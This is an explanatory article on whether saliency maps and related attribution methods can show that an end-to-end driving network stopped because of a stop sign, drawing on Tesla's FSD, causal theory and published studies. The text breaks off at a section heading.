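# Can a saliency map show that a driving network stopped because of a stop sign?

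## What does it mean to say that a network stopped because of a stop sign?

Some self-driving cars use a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples. The network takes in camera images and controls steering, acceleration and braking. Suppose such a car stops at a junction, and an engineer makes a saliency map of that moment. A saliency map is a heatmap over the input that scores how much each part matters to one output, here the braking. The meaning of "matters" depends on the method used to compute the scores. The brightest patch on the engineer's map is over the stop sign.

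"The car stopped because of the sign" can mean several things, and a heatmap is much better evidence for some of them than for others. This matters because people naturally draw that conclusion from the heatmap, and it can easily lead them to trust the car at the next sign.

### How a car learns to stop without a rule for stopping

A conventional self-driving car uses a chain of separate modules to detect objects, plan a path and work the controls. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020) say in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* that a major advantage of this design is that engineers can trace a mistake to the module at fault. If a modular car stops at a junction, someone can find out why by checking whether the detector reported a stop sign and whether the planner then applied its rule for stop signs.

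End-to-end driving replaces the chain with one trained network that maps sensor input to control, or to a path for the car to follow, without hand-written rules in between. The network's policy is its learned mapping from what the car observes to what the car does. Most of the end-to-end policies in the survey came from imitation learning, in which engineers record human drivers, pair the camera footage with what the driver did at each moment, and adjust the network until its output is close to the driver's action. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN learned to predict a steering angle well enough to follow a lane on public roads, and the chip maker NVIDIA later trained a much larger network to steer a commercial car, but neither network had to learn when to stop.

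The recordings don't indicate which part of the scene the driver responded to. Training favours any feature of the input that predicts the driver's action, and a cue is any feature that a policy may use in this way. Tampuu and colleagues present the freedom to use any cue as a strength. For example, a network could detect a hidden car at night from the reflection of its headlights on other objects, which a modular system would have discarded. They also concede that this freedom makes a particular decision much harder to explain.

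The best-known example of learned stopping comes from Tesla. In August 2023 its chief executive, Elon Musk, livestreamed a drive in a Model S running version 12 of Full Self-Driving, which Tesla was still testing internally, according to Electrek. Musk said the software had no line of code for stopping at stop signs, as Kothari (2023) reported in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*. By Musk's count, version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++, and version 12 had almost none of them. The design later reached customers. Fortune (2024) described version 12 as the first to drop hand-written driving commands entirely. Fortune (2025) dated the complete switch to the end of September 2024, with city driving switched first.

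Tesla still describes its system in these terms. *Article 39*, a dashboard of safety evidence that Tesla compiled to win European approval, describes a network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". It lists a grasp of traffic rules and signals among the "natural emergent properties" of that learning. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, written for customers, says more cautiously that the car "attempts to drive" to the destination, which includes stopping at intersections.

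After a conference talk in October 2025, Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, explained that training adjusts the whole network at once, from the controls back to the sensor inputs, as Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reported. A viewer's notes on that talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, record a slide about the "need to learn the correct causal mapping" from 2 billion input tokens (small chunks of data) to two output tokens, steering and acceleration. Elluswamy made the same point in June 2026, and a Chinese commentary on that later talk, *特斯拉CVPR 2026 演讲全文和详解* by 天天值得买 (2026), explains the input count. Seven cameras each take 36 five-megapixel frames a second, and the network receives 30 seconds of them in patches of five by five pixels. That makes about 1.5 billion patches, before adding maps, motion data and audio, and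 a stop sign fills very few of them. Learning the correct mapping is hard because a great many mappings fit the same recordings and only some of them depend on the sign.

### Five claims in one sentence

Someone who points at the heatmap and says "it stopped because of the sign" may have any of these in mind:

1. The network's input contains the sign.
2. The network's output is sensitive to the pixels that show the sign.
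3. The sign caused this stop.
4. The network follows the rule "stop at stop signs".
5. People can rely on the stopping behaviour.

The presence of a stop sign in the input doesn't show that the network stopped because of it, since the network's output might have been exactly the same without the sign.

A network is sensitive to a stop sign if some change to the sign's pixels would change the network's output. This is a weak claim, because the change in output may be tiny. A car that brakes at 79% of full force instead of 80% still stops. The change to the pixels may also be only a slight brightening, which leaves a clear stop sign in the picture. Whether a saliency map measures even sensitivity depends on how engineers compute the map.

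According to 天天值得买, Elluswamy answered the complaint that end-to-end networks are black boxes by pointing out that Tesla's network also produces outputs people can read. Besides driving commands, it predicts the traffic lights and signs around the car, among much else, and outputs a reason in words. A correct "stop sign" prediction is good evidence that the network can extract the sign from the images. Whether the braking depends on that information still has to be checked, and the stated reason needs the same check.

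To say that a network stopped because of a stop sign is to make a claim about a single event. It means, roughly, that this car would not have stopped here if the sign had been missing and the rest of the scene unchanged. The sign's influence must therefore be large enough to determine whether the car stops. The same question arises when a car stops and nobody wanted it to. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports two cases in the United States in which Teslas stood still in live traffic lanes while driver assistance was active. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public record. A heatmap from the last seconds before they stopped might have suggested where to look, but investigators would still have had to establish what, if anything, in the scene made the cars stop.

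A sign can cause one stop without the network following any rule about signs. The policy might respond to a sign only where a white line also crosses the road, or only in daylight, whereas the legal rule covers every approach to a stop sign, including those nobody has driven yet. The rule also requires more than the human drivers in the recordings do. During the 2023 livestream, Elluswamy cited Tesla data showing that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* reports that Musk had first put the figure at 5% and remarked that drivers usually creep forward at a few miles per hour while they look around. At one junction, the Model S likewise slowed for the sign but rolled over the painted marker without halting. Kothari noted that Musk said Tesla had specially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators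 insisted. A close copy of the average driver would presumably have learned something like "slow down and look". The sign could then cause every slowdown even though the network's policy was not the legal rule.

To call a system reliable at stop signs is to claim that it stops at a high rate and will keep doing so in future conditions. Between June and November 2025, Tesla's safety drivers tested its system on fixed routes in six European cities. By Tesla's count, it passed 2,516 of 2,707 stop-sign tests, or 92.9%, the second-lowest rate among the 24 kinds of interaction listed (intersections as a whole came to 99.2%). Drivers took over at about one stop sign in fourteen. A pass means that the safety driver did not take over, so the figure depends partly on the judgement of Tesla's own drivers. Tesla chose the routes for their difficulty, not as typical driving, and classed none of the failures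 as safety-critical. In September 2026, Lambert's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* reported that a Model 3 had driven through a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed Stephen Field, an 82-year-old man. Driver assistance was active by Tesla's own data, but the headline doesn't specify whether it was Full Self-Driving or the simpler Autopilot. One crash does not establish a rate, but it shows what is at stake when someone infers from one stop that a system stops for signs in general.

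The later claims among the five do not always imply the earlier ones. A policy that braked only for the word STOP painted on the road would be perfectly reliable in a town where every stop sign came with paint, even though the signs themselves would have caused none of its stops. Similarly, Tesla's pass rate is evidence about reliability, but it doesn't show which cue the network used at the 2,516 junctions where it succeeded.

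### Cause as what an intervention would change

The causal claim needs a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* starts from the common-sense idea that if C is a cause of E, then manipulating C in the right way is a way to change E. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher Jim Woodward have developed precise versions of this idea. Woodward's work includes *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997).

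Most of the difficulty lies in specifying "the right way" to manipulate C. A barometer's reading falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both, so pushing the needle down by hand doesn't produce a storm. The manipulation must be what the encyclopedia calls "surgical", meaning that it can change E only by changing C. A drug trial without a placebo group fails this condition, since patients may recover because they were given a pill, not because of the drug in it. Hiding a stop sign behind a grey square runs a similar risk, because the square is a new object in the scene and the car may respond to it.

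Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, express this idea in equations. Each variable in a model gets its value from an equation over the other variables. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Their running example is a forest fire that starts if there is lightning or if an arsonist lights a match. If an intervention sets the lightning to zero, the fire depends only on the match.

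For the car, let S be 1 if the camera image shows a stop sign and 0 if it does not. Let W do the same for the painted word, let R stand for everything else in the input, and let B be 1 if the car stops. The policy supplies the equation

B = f(S, W, R).

On the simplest version of the definition, the sign caused the stop if B is 1 in the original scene and 0 after an intervention that sets S to 0 and holds W and R fixed. R includes the car in front, so this test excludes any effect the sign has through that car. If the car ahead stops for the sign and the network brakes for the car, the sign is a cause of the stop in the ordinary sense, but not through its own pixels, which are what the map highlights.

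The definition also depends on the choice of variables. Halpern and Pearl accept that C may cause E in one model but not in a very similar one, and they consider this a strength because it shifts the debate to which model is better. In the stop-sign case, S = 0 might mean empty sky, a blank red octagon or a speed-limit sign on the same pole, and a policy could respond differently to each.

The discussion so far concerns one stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) distinguishes token causation, which relates particular events ("the drought caused the famine"), from type causation, which relates kinds of events ("drowsy driving causes crashes"). "The sign caused this stop" is a token claim, while "stop signs make this car stop" is a type claim and much closer to the rule. A map of one moment can bear directly on the token claim at most. Supporting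 the type claim takes many scenes, however sharp the map is.

The simple version of the definition is known to fail when something else would have produced the same effect. Halpern and Pearl describe two fires that advance on a house. Fire A arrives first and burns it down. Fire B would have burned it down anyway, yet most people (and many juries) would say that fire A did it. Halpern and Pearl therefore require only that the effect depend on its cause under some contingency, for example that fire B had never started, provided that the contingency does not interfere with the process that actually produced the effect. Junctions often contain other things that would have made the network stop without the stop sign, as the numbers below illustrate.

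### An invented example: 1,000 approaches

Suppose that engineers record an expert driver on 1,000 approaches to junctions. The expert stops at every junction with a stop sign and at no others. Most junctions have both a stop sign and the painted word STOP, or neither. All the figures are made up.

| Scene | Approaches | Expert | Policy that depends only on the paint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign and paint | 480 | stops | stops |
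| Neither | 500 | drives on | drives on |
| Sign alone | 12 | stops | drives on |
| Paint alone | 8 | drives on | stops |

The paint policy agrees with the expert on 480 + 500 = 980 approaches, or 98%, even though it has learned nothing about signs. Its twelve missed stops are dangerous and its eight needless stops are a nuisance, but all twenty mistakes occur in rare scenes. If the engineers test it on 100 fresh approaches with the same mix of scenes, the chance that it makes no mistakes is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%. If the data came from real drivers, who roll through signs as often as Tesla's figure suggests, variation in their behavior could easily hide a gap of two percentage points.

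Comparing how often the car stops with and without a sign does not show whether the sign causes the stop either. The paint policy stops on 480 of the 492 approaches that have a sign (97.6%) and on 8 of the 508 that have none (1.6%). Anyone who saw only those figures would conclude that the car stops for signs. As in the barometer example, the two things have a common cause. The people who laid out the junction put in both the sign and the paint, so an approach without a sign nearly always has no paint. An intervention breaks that link. If we remove the sign from the image in one of the 480 ordinary scenes and leave the paint, the paint policy still stops.

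Two more policies fit the recordings even better than the paint policy does. One stops if it finds either cue, and agrees with the expert on 992 approaches. The other stops only if it finds both, and agrees on 988. These two, the paint policy, and the policy that depends only on the sign differ only slightly in how well they imitate the expert. Removing one cue at a time from a single ordinary scene distinguishes all four.

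| Policy stops for | Agrees with expert | Sign removed | Paint removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| the sign only | 1,000 | drives on | stops |
| the paint only | 980 | stops | drives on |
| either one | 992 | stops | stops |
| both together | 988 | drives on | drives on |

The policy that stops for either the sign or the paint works like the case of the second fire. The sign and the paint are redundant cues: each is enough to trigger the stop, so the car still stops if only one is removed. An engineer who removed only the sign might well conclude that it had played no part. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition it did play a part, because the stop depends on the sign once the paint is gone. The engineer has to remove both to find this out.

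## How is a saliency map of a driving decision made, and what does it measure?

"Saliency" has two meanings in research on driving, and only one concerns a network's own decisions. In the study of human vision, a saliency map marks where people look. Aksoy, Yazıcı and Kasap (2020), in *See, Attend and Brake*, trained a network on laboratory records of drivers' attention to predict such a map for a new road scene. A bright stop sign on their map means that a human driver would probably look at the sign. They fed the predicted map into a second module that decided whether to brake, so the map was an input to the decision, not an explanation of it. Gaze is also an imperfect guide to why a human driver acted, because it is noisy and may not land on the object that influenced the driver, as Li, Chan and Chen (2020) note in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*.

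The engineer's map at the junction is of the other kind, which researchers also call attribution. It scores the input for one output of a trained policy. Methods for computing the score differ so much that two maps of the same stop can give the sign different scores even when both are computed correctly.

### One map, one output

A driving network usually has several outputs that a saliency map could explain. Tampuu and colleagues list steering angle, speed, acceleration, braking, waypoints (the points the car should pass through next) and cost maps that show where it is safe to drive. Two of the best-known sets of saliency maps for driving explain steering. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) maps NVIDIA's PilotNet, whose output is the inverse of the car's turning radius. *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving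 Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) uses the same output and leaves out every frame in which the car was moving at less than one metre per second. A stop sign highlighted on either map would be evidence about steering, not about why the car stopped.

Planners that output a path have no single number for "brake". In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure how far the planned path moves when part of the input is missing, using the straight-line (L2) distance between the old and new waypoints. By that measure, a region that shifts the path sideways can score as high as one that makes the car stop short. To study stopping, it would be better to explain a quantity such as the distance the car plans to cover in the next three seconds. Some planners score many candidate paths and pick one. For a planner of this type, *Driving the Wrong Way*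 (2026) reports that attributions can differ considerably between candidates, so the map for "stop at the line" may differ from the map for "drive on".

Even when a network chooses only between braking and going, a map of its raw score for braking can differ from a map of the probability computed from that score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used raw scores and pointed out that a probability can also rise because the scores of the other options fall. A patch might therefore be bright on a map of braking probability only because it lowers the score for going. With two options, the slope of the braking probability P with respect to the braking score is P(1 − P). This slope is 0.25 when P is 0.5 and about 0.01 when P is 0.99, so a slope-based map of the probability gets fainter as the network becomes more certain about braking.

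In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) made saliency maps for both the choice of action and the estimate of future score in the same game-playing networks. They found that the most salient regions were generally very different for the two outputs.

### Methods based on slopes

**The gradient.** Write b(x) for the braking output when the camera image is x. The simplest saliency score for pixel i is the size of the slope of b with respect to that pixel:

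score(i) = |∂b/∂xᵢ|

For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues take the largest of the three values for red, green and blue at each pixel. They justify using slopes on the grounds that any smooth function looks like a straight line close up, so the slopes act like the weights of a linear model near the given image. The whole map takes one backward pass through the network, using backpropagation, the same procedure that finds slopes during training.

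The gradient map shows which pixels need to change least to affect the output most. Because the formula takes absolute values, a pixel that favours braking looks the same as one that favours going. The bigger limitation is that the slope describes the effect of tiny changes, and removing a stop sign is a large one. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example in which the output rises in step with x until it reaches 1, then stays there. At x = 2 the slope is zero, even though reducing x to 0 would reduce the output to 0. Similarly, when the brake is already fully on, the slope for the stop sign's pixels can be close to zero even if removing the sign would release the brake.

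**Integrated gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to start from a baseline image x′, usually a black one, and fade the real image in. The method adds up the slopes along the way:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂b(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

Here t runs from 0 (all baseline) to 1 (the real image), and in practice 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are enough. The scores add up exactly to b(x) − b(x′), a property called completeness. Each score is therefore a share, possibly negative, of the difference in braking output between the real scene and the baseline.

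The choice of baseline affects the result. With a black baseline, any black pixel scores zero because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, so the tyres and shadow of a car ahead could vanish from the map even if the network relied on them. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which introduced a related method called DeepLIFT, advises users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" A black image is an odd baseline for a stop sign. Sundararajan and colleagues also proved that their straight-line fade is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accepts such results but warns that they don't make the method "assumption-free", since each proof applies only to a class of methods chosen in advance.

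**Grad-CAM.** The networks in the older driving studies are mostly convolutional. They pass the image through layers of filters, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly its pattern appears at each place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, apply the gradient to the last of these layers instead of the pixels. The method first gives each feature map Aₖ one weight, the average slope of the output over all Z cells of the grid, and then adds the weighted maps and discards negative values:

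wₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂b/∂Aₖ(cell)

map = max(0, Σ wₖAₖ)

Grad-CAM shows roughly where the network finds patterns that, on average, raise the chosen output. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, its map closely resembled one made by covering the image patch by patch, and took a small fraction of the computation. The map is coarse (14 by 14 cells in two of the networks tested), so a distant stop sign may share a cell with its pole, a hedge and some sky.

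If the engineer explains speed instead of braking, a stop sign lowers the output, and the max(0, …) step erases the sign from the map. The engineer can avoid this by explaining minus the speed. The averaging step causes a less obvious problem because it gives each filter one weight for the entire picture. Suppose a filter detects stop signs at a junction, and later layers use only its response on the right-hand side, where the car's own sign stands. A second sign facing the crossing road would still light up on the map, because the filter responds there too.

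In 2020, Tampuu and colleagues knew of no notable use of gradient-based maps in end-to-end driving, but such work has appeared since. *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) adapts Grad-CAM to predicted waypoints. It uses gradients for each of two directions and combines the two results into one magnitude. While the car waited to turn at an intersection, the map was bright at the stop line and on the passing traffic. Since a magnitude has no sign, such a map can't distinguish the parts of the image that hold the car back from those that move it forward.

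### Methods that read the network's activity

**VisualBackProp.** NVIDIA engineers needed a map that could run in real time in a test car, and Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016) describe the result in *VisualBackProp*. It uses the strength of the filters' responses and no slopes at all:

1. Average the feature maps in each convolutional layer, which leaves one grid per layer.
2. Enlarge the grid from the deepest layer to the size of the one before it.
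3. Multiply the two grids, cell by cell.
4. Enlarge the product and repeat until it has the size of the input image, then rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

A region ends up bright if it produces strong responses at every level. The paper expresses the score of a pixel X as a sum over all the chains of connected neurons that lead from X to the last convolutional layer:

score(X) = c × (value of X) × Σ over chains (product of the activations along the chain)

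This formula does not include the braking output. PilotNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, which turn the filters' responses into a steering command, and VisualBackProp does not use those last three. If a network of this design had one output for steering and another for braking, both would get the same map. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021), a study of a small self-driving vehicle, makes the same criticism. It says that because the method ignores the fully connected layers, it is hard to say that the highlighted region contributes to the output. Bojarski and colleagues' theory is consistent with this, since it defines a pixel's contribution to the last convolutional layer. NVIDIA ran an experiment on PilotNet to test whether the highlighted regions also control the steering.

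**Attention weights.** Some networks contain a built-in step, known as attention, that scales the information from different parts of the image before passing it on. Kim and Canny's network divides the picture into 10 by 20 cells. For each cell it computes a relevance score eᵢ from the cell's features and its memory of earlier frames, and turns the scores into weights:

aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(e₂₀₀))

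The network then multiplies each cell's features by its weight. Drawing the weights over the image produces a heatmap without extra computation. The weights always add up to 1, so their average is always 0.005, and if one cell is above that average, others must be below it, even on an empty road.

The map shows how much of each cell's information the network passed to its later layers, which may not use it. Kim and Canny expected attention to fall on trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand, because the network has to pass on anything that might matter. They therefore treated attended regions as *potential* influences and masked them one at a time to find the real ones. Raw attention maps can also be hard to read. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) describes the maps from a driving network's standard attention layer as vague. In *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction*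 (2024), the raw attention map for "move forward" covers flower beds and a distant traffic sign. Yang and colleagues add that in modern planners with many components, internal attention may have little to do with where the visual evidence was.

Researchers have recently begun to study the network's internal features as well as heatmaps. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) found features in a planner that respond to stop signs, and they could change the planner's braking by adjusting individual features.

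### Methods that hide part of the scene

**Occlusion and blur.** The most direct approach is to cover a patch P of the image, run the network again and record the change:

score(P) = b(x) − b(x with P hidden)

*A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes an early version, by Zeiler and Fergus, as plotting the probability of the correct class against the position of a grey patch. The score measures the effect of covering that part of the image with grey, and its sign shows whether the probability rose or fell. But the grey square can itself affect the network's output. Greydanus and colleagues remark that adding one might make a classifier more confident that it sees an elephant.

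They blur the region instead. Let G be a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen point and fades to 0 around it. The altered frame and the score are

x̃ = (1 − G) × x + G × blurred(x)

score = ½ × ‖u(x) − u(x̃)‖²

where u is the list of raw scores for all the possible actions. Blurring makes the policy less certain about what is at that point without adding hard edges. Squaring the difference discards its direction, so this score measures how much the policy changes and leaves open whether it moved toward braking. The method is also slower than a gradient. With one score for every fifth pixel in each direction, a frame of 80 by 80 pixels takes 256 runs of the network.

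Greydanus and colleagues blur only the current frame, although their agents have a memory. In the game Pong, the map was dark on the ball as it approached the agent's paddle. They attributed this to the ball's motion being so predictable that the agent needed little from any single frame. A map could easily be dark on a stop sign for the same reason. Tesla's network receives half a minute of video, and a sign that has been in view for five seconds appears in about 180 frames from one camera, so blurring it in only the last frame leaves about 179 clear views.

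A patch may cover half a sign and half a hedge, so some methods remove whole objects instead. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) proposes painting over one detected object at a time in the background colour and recording the change in the value the agent assigns to its action. Li and colleagues apply a similar idea to driving. Their model classifies a short video clip as "Go" or "Stop". When the output is "Stop", a detector and tracker find the objects in the clip, and the method removes each one in turn from every frame and runs the model again. The network's layers treat the removed area as missing data, which avoids the grey-square problem. The method then selects the object whose removal gives "Go" the highest score.

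The method always selects an object, even if the model would still have stopped without it. It can't select a stop sign, because Li and colleagues considered only vehicles and pedestrians as candidates. Their dataset has a category for drivers who stop for a sign, but they left it out of the evaluation. When explaining how they trained the model, they also describe a car that stops behind another at a red light. Removing the car in front may not change anything, because the light is still red.

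Yang and colleagues also test what happens when only some parts of the images are kept. They divide the images from six cameras into small regions and give each set of regions two scores. The necessity score is how far the planned path moves when those regions are removed. The sufficiency score is minus the distance the path moves when only those regions remain, so the best possible value is zero. They use a weighted sum of the two scores to search for the most important regions.

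### The sign and the paint, worked through

In the invented example of 1,000 approaches, one policy stopped for either the sign or the painted word, and another needed both. Let s be 1 when the sign is fully visible and 0 when it is gone, with values in between for a faded sign, and let m be the same for the painted marking. The two policies become

- either cue suffices: f = min(1, s + m)
- both are needed: f = s × m

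At an ordinary junction s = m = 1, and both formulas give 1, so the car stops.

*Gradient.* Under the "either" rule, s + m is 2, well above the cap, so lowering s to 0.99 leaves f at 1. The same is true of lowering m, so the slope is 0 for both the sign and the paint. Under the "both" rule, lowering s to 0.99 lowers f to 0.99, and the slope is 1 for each cue.

Under the "either" rule, hiding the sign leaves the output at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so its effect is 1 − 1 = 0. Under the "both" rule, the output drops to 0 × 1 = 0, so the effect is 1 − 0 = 1. Hiding the paint instead gives the same results.

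Integrated gradients from a zero baseline fades both cues in together, so s = m = t. Under "either", f = min(1, 2t) stops rising at t = ½, so the slope with respect to s is 1 for the first half of the fade and 0 for the second, and the score is 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½. Under "both", the slope with respect to s is m, which equals t. The score is the average of t between 0 and 1, which is also ½.

*Shapley values*, a method from the theory of cost sharing, add the cues one at a time in every possible order and average what each contributes. Under "either", the first cue added raises f from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Under "both", f stays at 0 until the second cue raises it to 1. Each cue comes first in one of the two orders, so its average contribution is (1 + 0)/2 = ½ under each rule.

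The table adds the two policies that depend on a single cue (f = s and f = m) and one that uses neither cue and stops for something else, such as the car in front. Each cell gives the sign's score, then the paint's.

| Policy stops for | Gradient | Hiding one cue | Integrated gradients or Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| the sign only | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| the paint only | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| either one | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
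| both together | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |
| neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The gradient and the hiding test can't distinguish a policy with two redundant cues from a policy that ignores both. Shrikumar and colleagues used this case, in which either input is enough, as an objection to both kinds of method. Integrated gradients and Shapley values detect the redundant cues, but they give the same result whether either cue is enough to stop the car or both are needed. Any method whose scores add up to the total change in f, and which treats interchangeable cues alike, must give each cue half of the total, which is 1 in both cases. In this simplified example, an engineer could tell all five policies apart by comparing the last two columns. A real network would have to process half-faded signs that it may never have seen in training, and its response to them might mean very little.

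Yang and colleagues' two scores also distinguish the rules when they are kept separate. Under "either", the sign alone is enough for the stop (sufficiency 0), and removing it changes nothing (necessity 0). Under "both", the sign alone is not enough (sufficiency −1), and removing it cancels the stop (necessity 1). Adding the two scores with equal weights gives 0 for both rules, so the sum cannot distinguish them.

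The engineer can also choose a different baseline. If integrated gradients starts from a scene that has the paint but not the sign, only s changes, so by completeness the sign's score must equal f(1, 1) − f(0, 1). This is the same score the hiding test gives, 0 under "either" and 1 under "both".

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different attributions for the same output. Sundararajan and colleagues consider f = min(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline and inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to x₁, the smaller input, which sets the limit, while Shapley values split it equally. They call the choice between the two methods "somewhat subjective". If a car followed this rule, with a faded sign as the smaller input and fresh paint as the larger, integrated gradients would put all of the map's brightness on the sign, and Shapley values would put half of it there.

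### Reading a bright sign and a dark one

| Method | What a bright patch on the sign means | What a dark patch doesn't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A slight change to those pixels would alter the chosen output | The sign is the sole cause, but the output is already at its limit |
| Integrated gradients | Those pixels account for a share of the output's difference from the baseline | Their effects cancel during the fade, or their colours match the baseline |
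| Grad-CAM | Filters that raise the output, on average, respond in that area | The sign lowers the chosen output, as it would for speed |
| VisualBackProp | Filters respond strongly there at every level | Later layers amplify a weak response |
| Occlusion or blur | Hiding that area in that way changes the output | Another cue, or an earlier frame, is enough for the stop |
| Object masking | Removing the sign changes the output | Another cue is enough, or the sign was never a candidate |
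| Attention weights | The network passed on more of the information from there | A strong feature with a small weight still decides the output |

VisualBackProp rescales every map to run from 0 to 1, so some patch is always the brightest, however small its raw score. The same is true of heatmaps from other methods if the software rescales them this way. If hiding the stop sign barely lowers the braking output, but hiding anything else changes it even less, the sign will be the brightest patch on the rescaled map. It will look important even though the car would have stopped without it.

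## What is the best evidence that highlighted objects drive the action?

The case for reading a saliency map as an explanation starts from the view that only a few of the things in front of a driver matter at any moment. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020) set out this view in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*. People driving down a busy street mostly ignore parked cars and pedestrians on the sidewalk, and watch the objects that could create a hazard. Xu and colleagues call these objects "action-inducing" because a change in their state, such as a pedestrian starting to cross, triggers an action by the vehicle.

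If so few objects can trigger an action, the possible reasons for it fit on a short list. Xu and colleagues listed 21 reasons for four actions, and online workers used them to label 22,924 short clips of crowded streets. "Traffic sign", one of the reasons for stopping or slowing down, applied 1,539 times, compared with 5,381 for traffic lights. On this view, a stop sign that is highlighted as the car stops is probably the reason for the stop, because few other things in the scene could be.

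Xu and colleagues then trained a network to predict both the actions and the reasons. Adding the reasons raised its F1 score for predicting actions from 0.675 to 0.734. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. Information about which objects matter evidently helps a network decide what to do.

It is less clear that the reasons a network outputs are the reasons for its own decisions. The labels record what people thought would justify an action, and the network learned to reproduce them. The full network scored 0.422 on reasons. A version trained only to give reasons, not to choose actions, scored 0.418, and one that used only general features of the whole scene, without picking out objects, scored 0.419. A correct "traffic sign" output therefore shows that the network recognises scenes in which people would give that reason.

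### Moving and masking the bright regions

The strongest evidence for saliency maps comes from experiments that altered the regions a map highlighted. In an early example, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) tested PilotNet, NVIDIA's steering network. They first showed that its maps looked sensible. On one street, the map was bright on the lane lines and the bottoms of cars, and dark on the nearly horizontal line of a crosswalk. Where the road had no lane markings, it was bright on the cars parked along the edge. The maps also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle of a kind that, as far as the researchers knew, had never appeared in the training data.

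They then tested whether these regions control the steering:

1. Select every pixel above a threshold on the map, and widen the selected regions by 30 pixels.
2. Shift the selected regions sideways, leave the rest of the image in place, and run the network.
3. Do the reverse, shifting the background and leaving the selected regions in place.
4. Shift the whole image, for comparison.

Across 200 images, shifting the highlighted regions changed PilotNet's steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the entire image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that the highlighted regions, taken together, contain most of the information PilotNet uses to steer.

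The test is easier to pass than it looks, though. Widening the salient regions by 30 pixels turns a single bright pixel into a patch about 60 pixels across. Bojarski and colleagues chose that amount by experiment and don't say what result they were aiming for. They also didn't compare their map with a cruder one, such as the output of a simple edge detector, which would pick out lane lines and kerbs too and might have done just as well. And because all the salient regions moved together, a particular car could have been bright on the map and contributed nothing to the action.

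The shift test also doesn't work for stopping. If a lane line moves 20 pixels to the left, the lane has moved and the steering should change. But if a stop sign moves 20 pixels to the left, there is still a stop sign at the same junction, so a network that brakes only because of the sign should brake exactly as before. The test would wrongly indicate that the sign is irrelevant.

Hiding a region is a better test for signs, and Kim and Canny used it to filter their attention maps. Their method scatters 500 random points over the map, more densely where attention is high, and groups neighbouring points into blobs. It then blacks out one blob at a time, runs the network again, and deletes the blob from the map if hiding it had no effect. On two sets of recordings, the filter discarded 62% and 58% of the blobs, so more than half the bright regions on the raw maps would have misled anyone who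 read them as causes of the steering. The filtered maps deserve more trust only because the remaining blobs passed the masking test.

The filter can discard objects that influence the network and keep ones that don't. If a stop sign and the painted word STOP are redundant cues, it discards both, and some of the 62% may have been redundant in this way. It may also keep an irrelevant blob because the network reacts to the black shape itself. Kim and Canny describe looking for a drop in accuracy, so a blob could also pass as irrelevant if hiding it moved the steering closer to the human driver's.

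*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) controls for the black-shape problem by also masking random patches. The method looks for weaknesses in a driving network and generates new training scenes to correct them. To make its heatmaps, it breaks the network's internal activity into visual concepts and locates each one in the image. In a sequence of 13 frames, masking the hottest regions clearly changed the steering, mostly in the early and middle frames. Masking the same number of patches in random places left the steering almost unchanged, so the effect depended on which parts of the image were covered.

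This test used a single sequence, and random patches are a fairly weak control because many will land on sky or empty road. Patches over other objects that look important would be a stronger control. The masking also stopped making a difference around the eighth key frame, when the steering command reached about −1.0, the end of its range. Do and colleagues suggest that the overall shape of the scene was driving the turn by then. The masked regions may also have still contributed, but with no visible effect because the command was already at its limit.

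### From steering to speed

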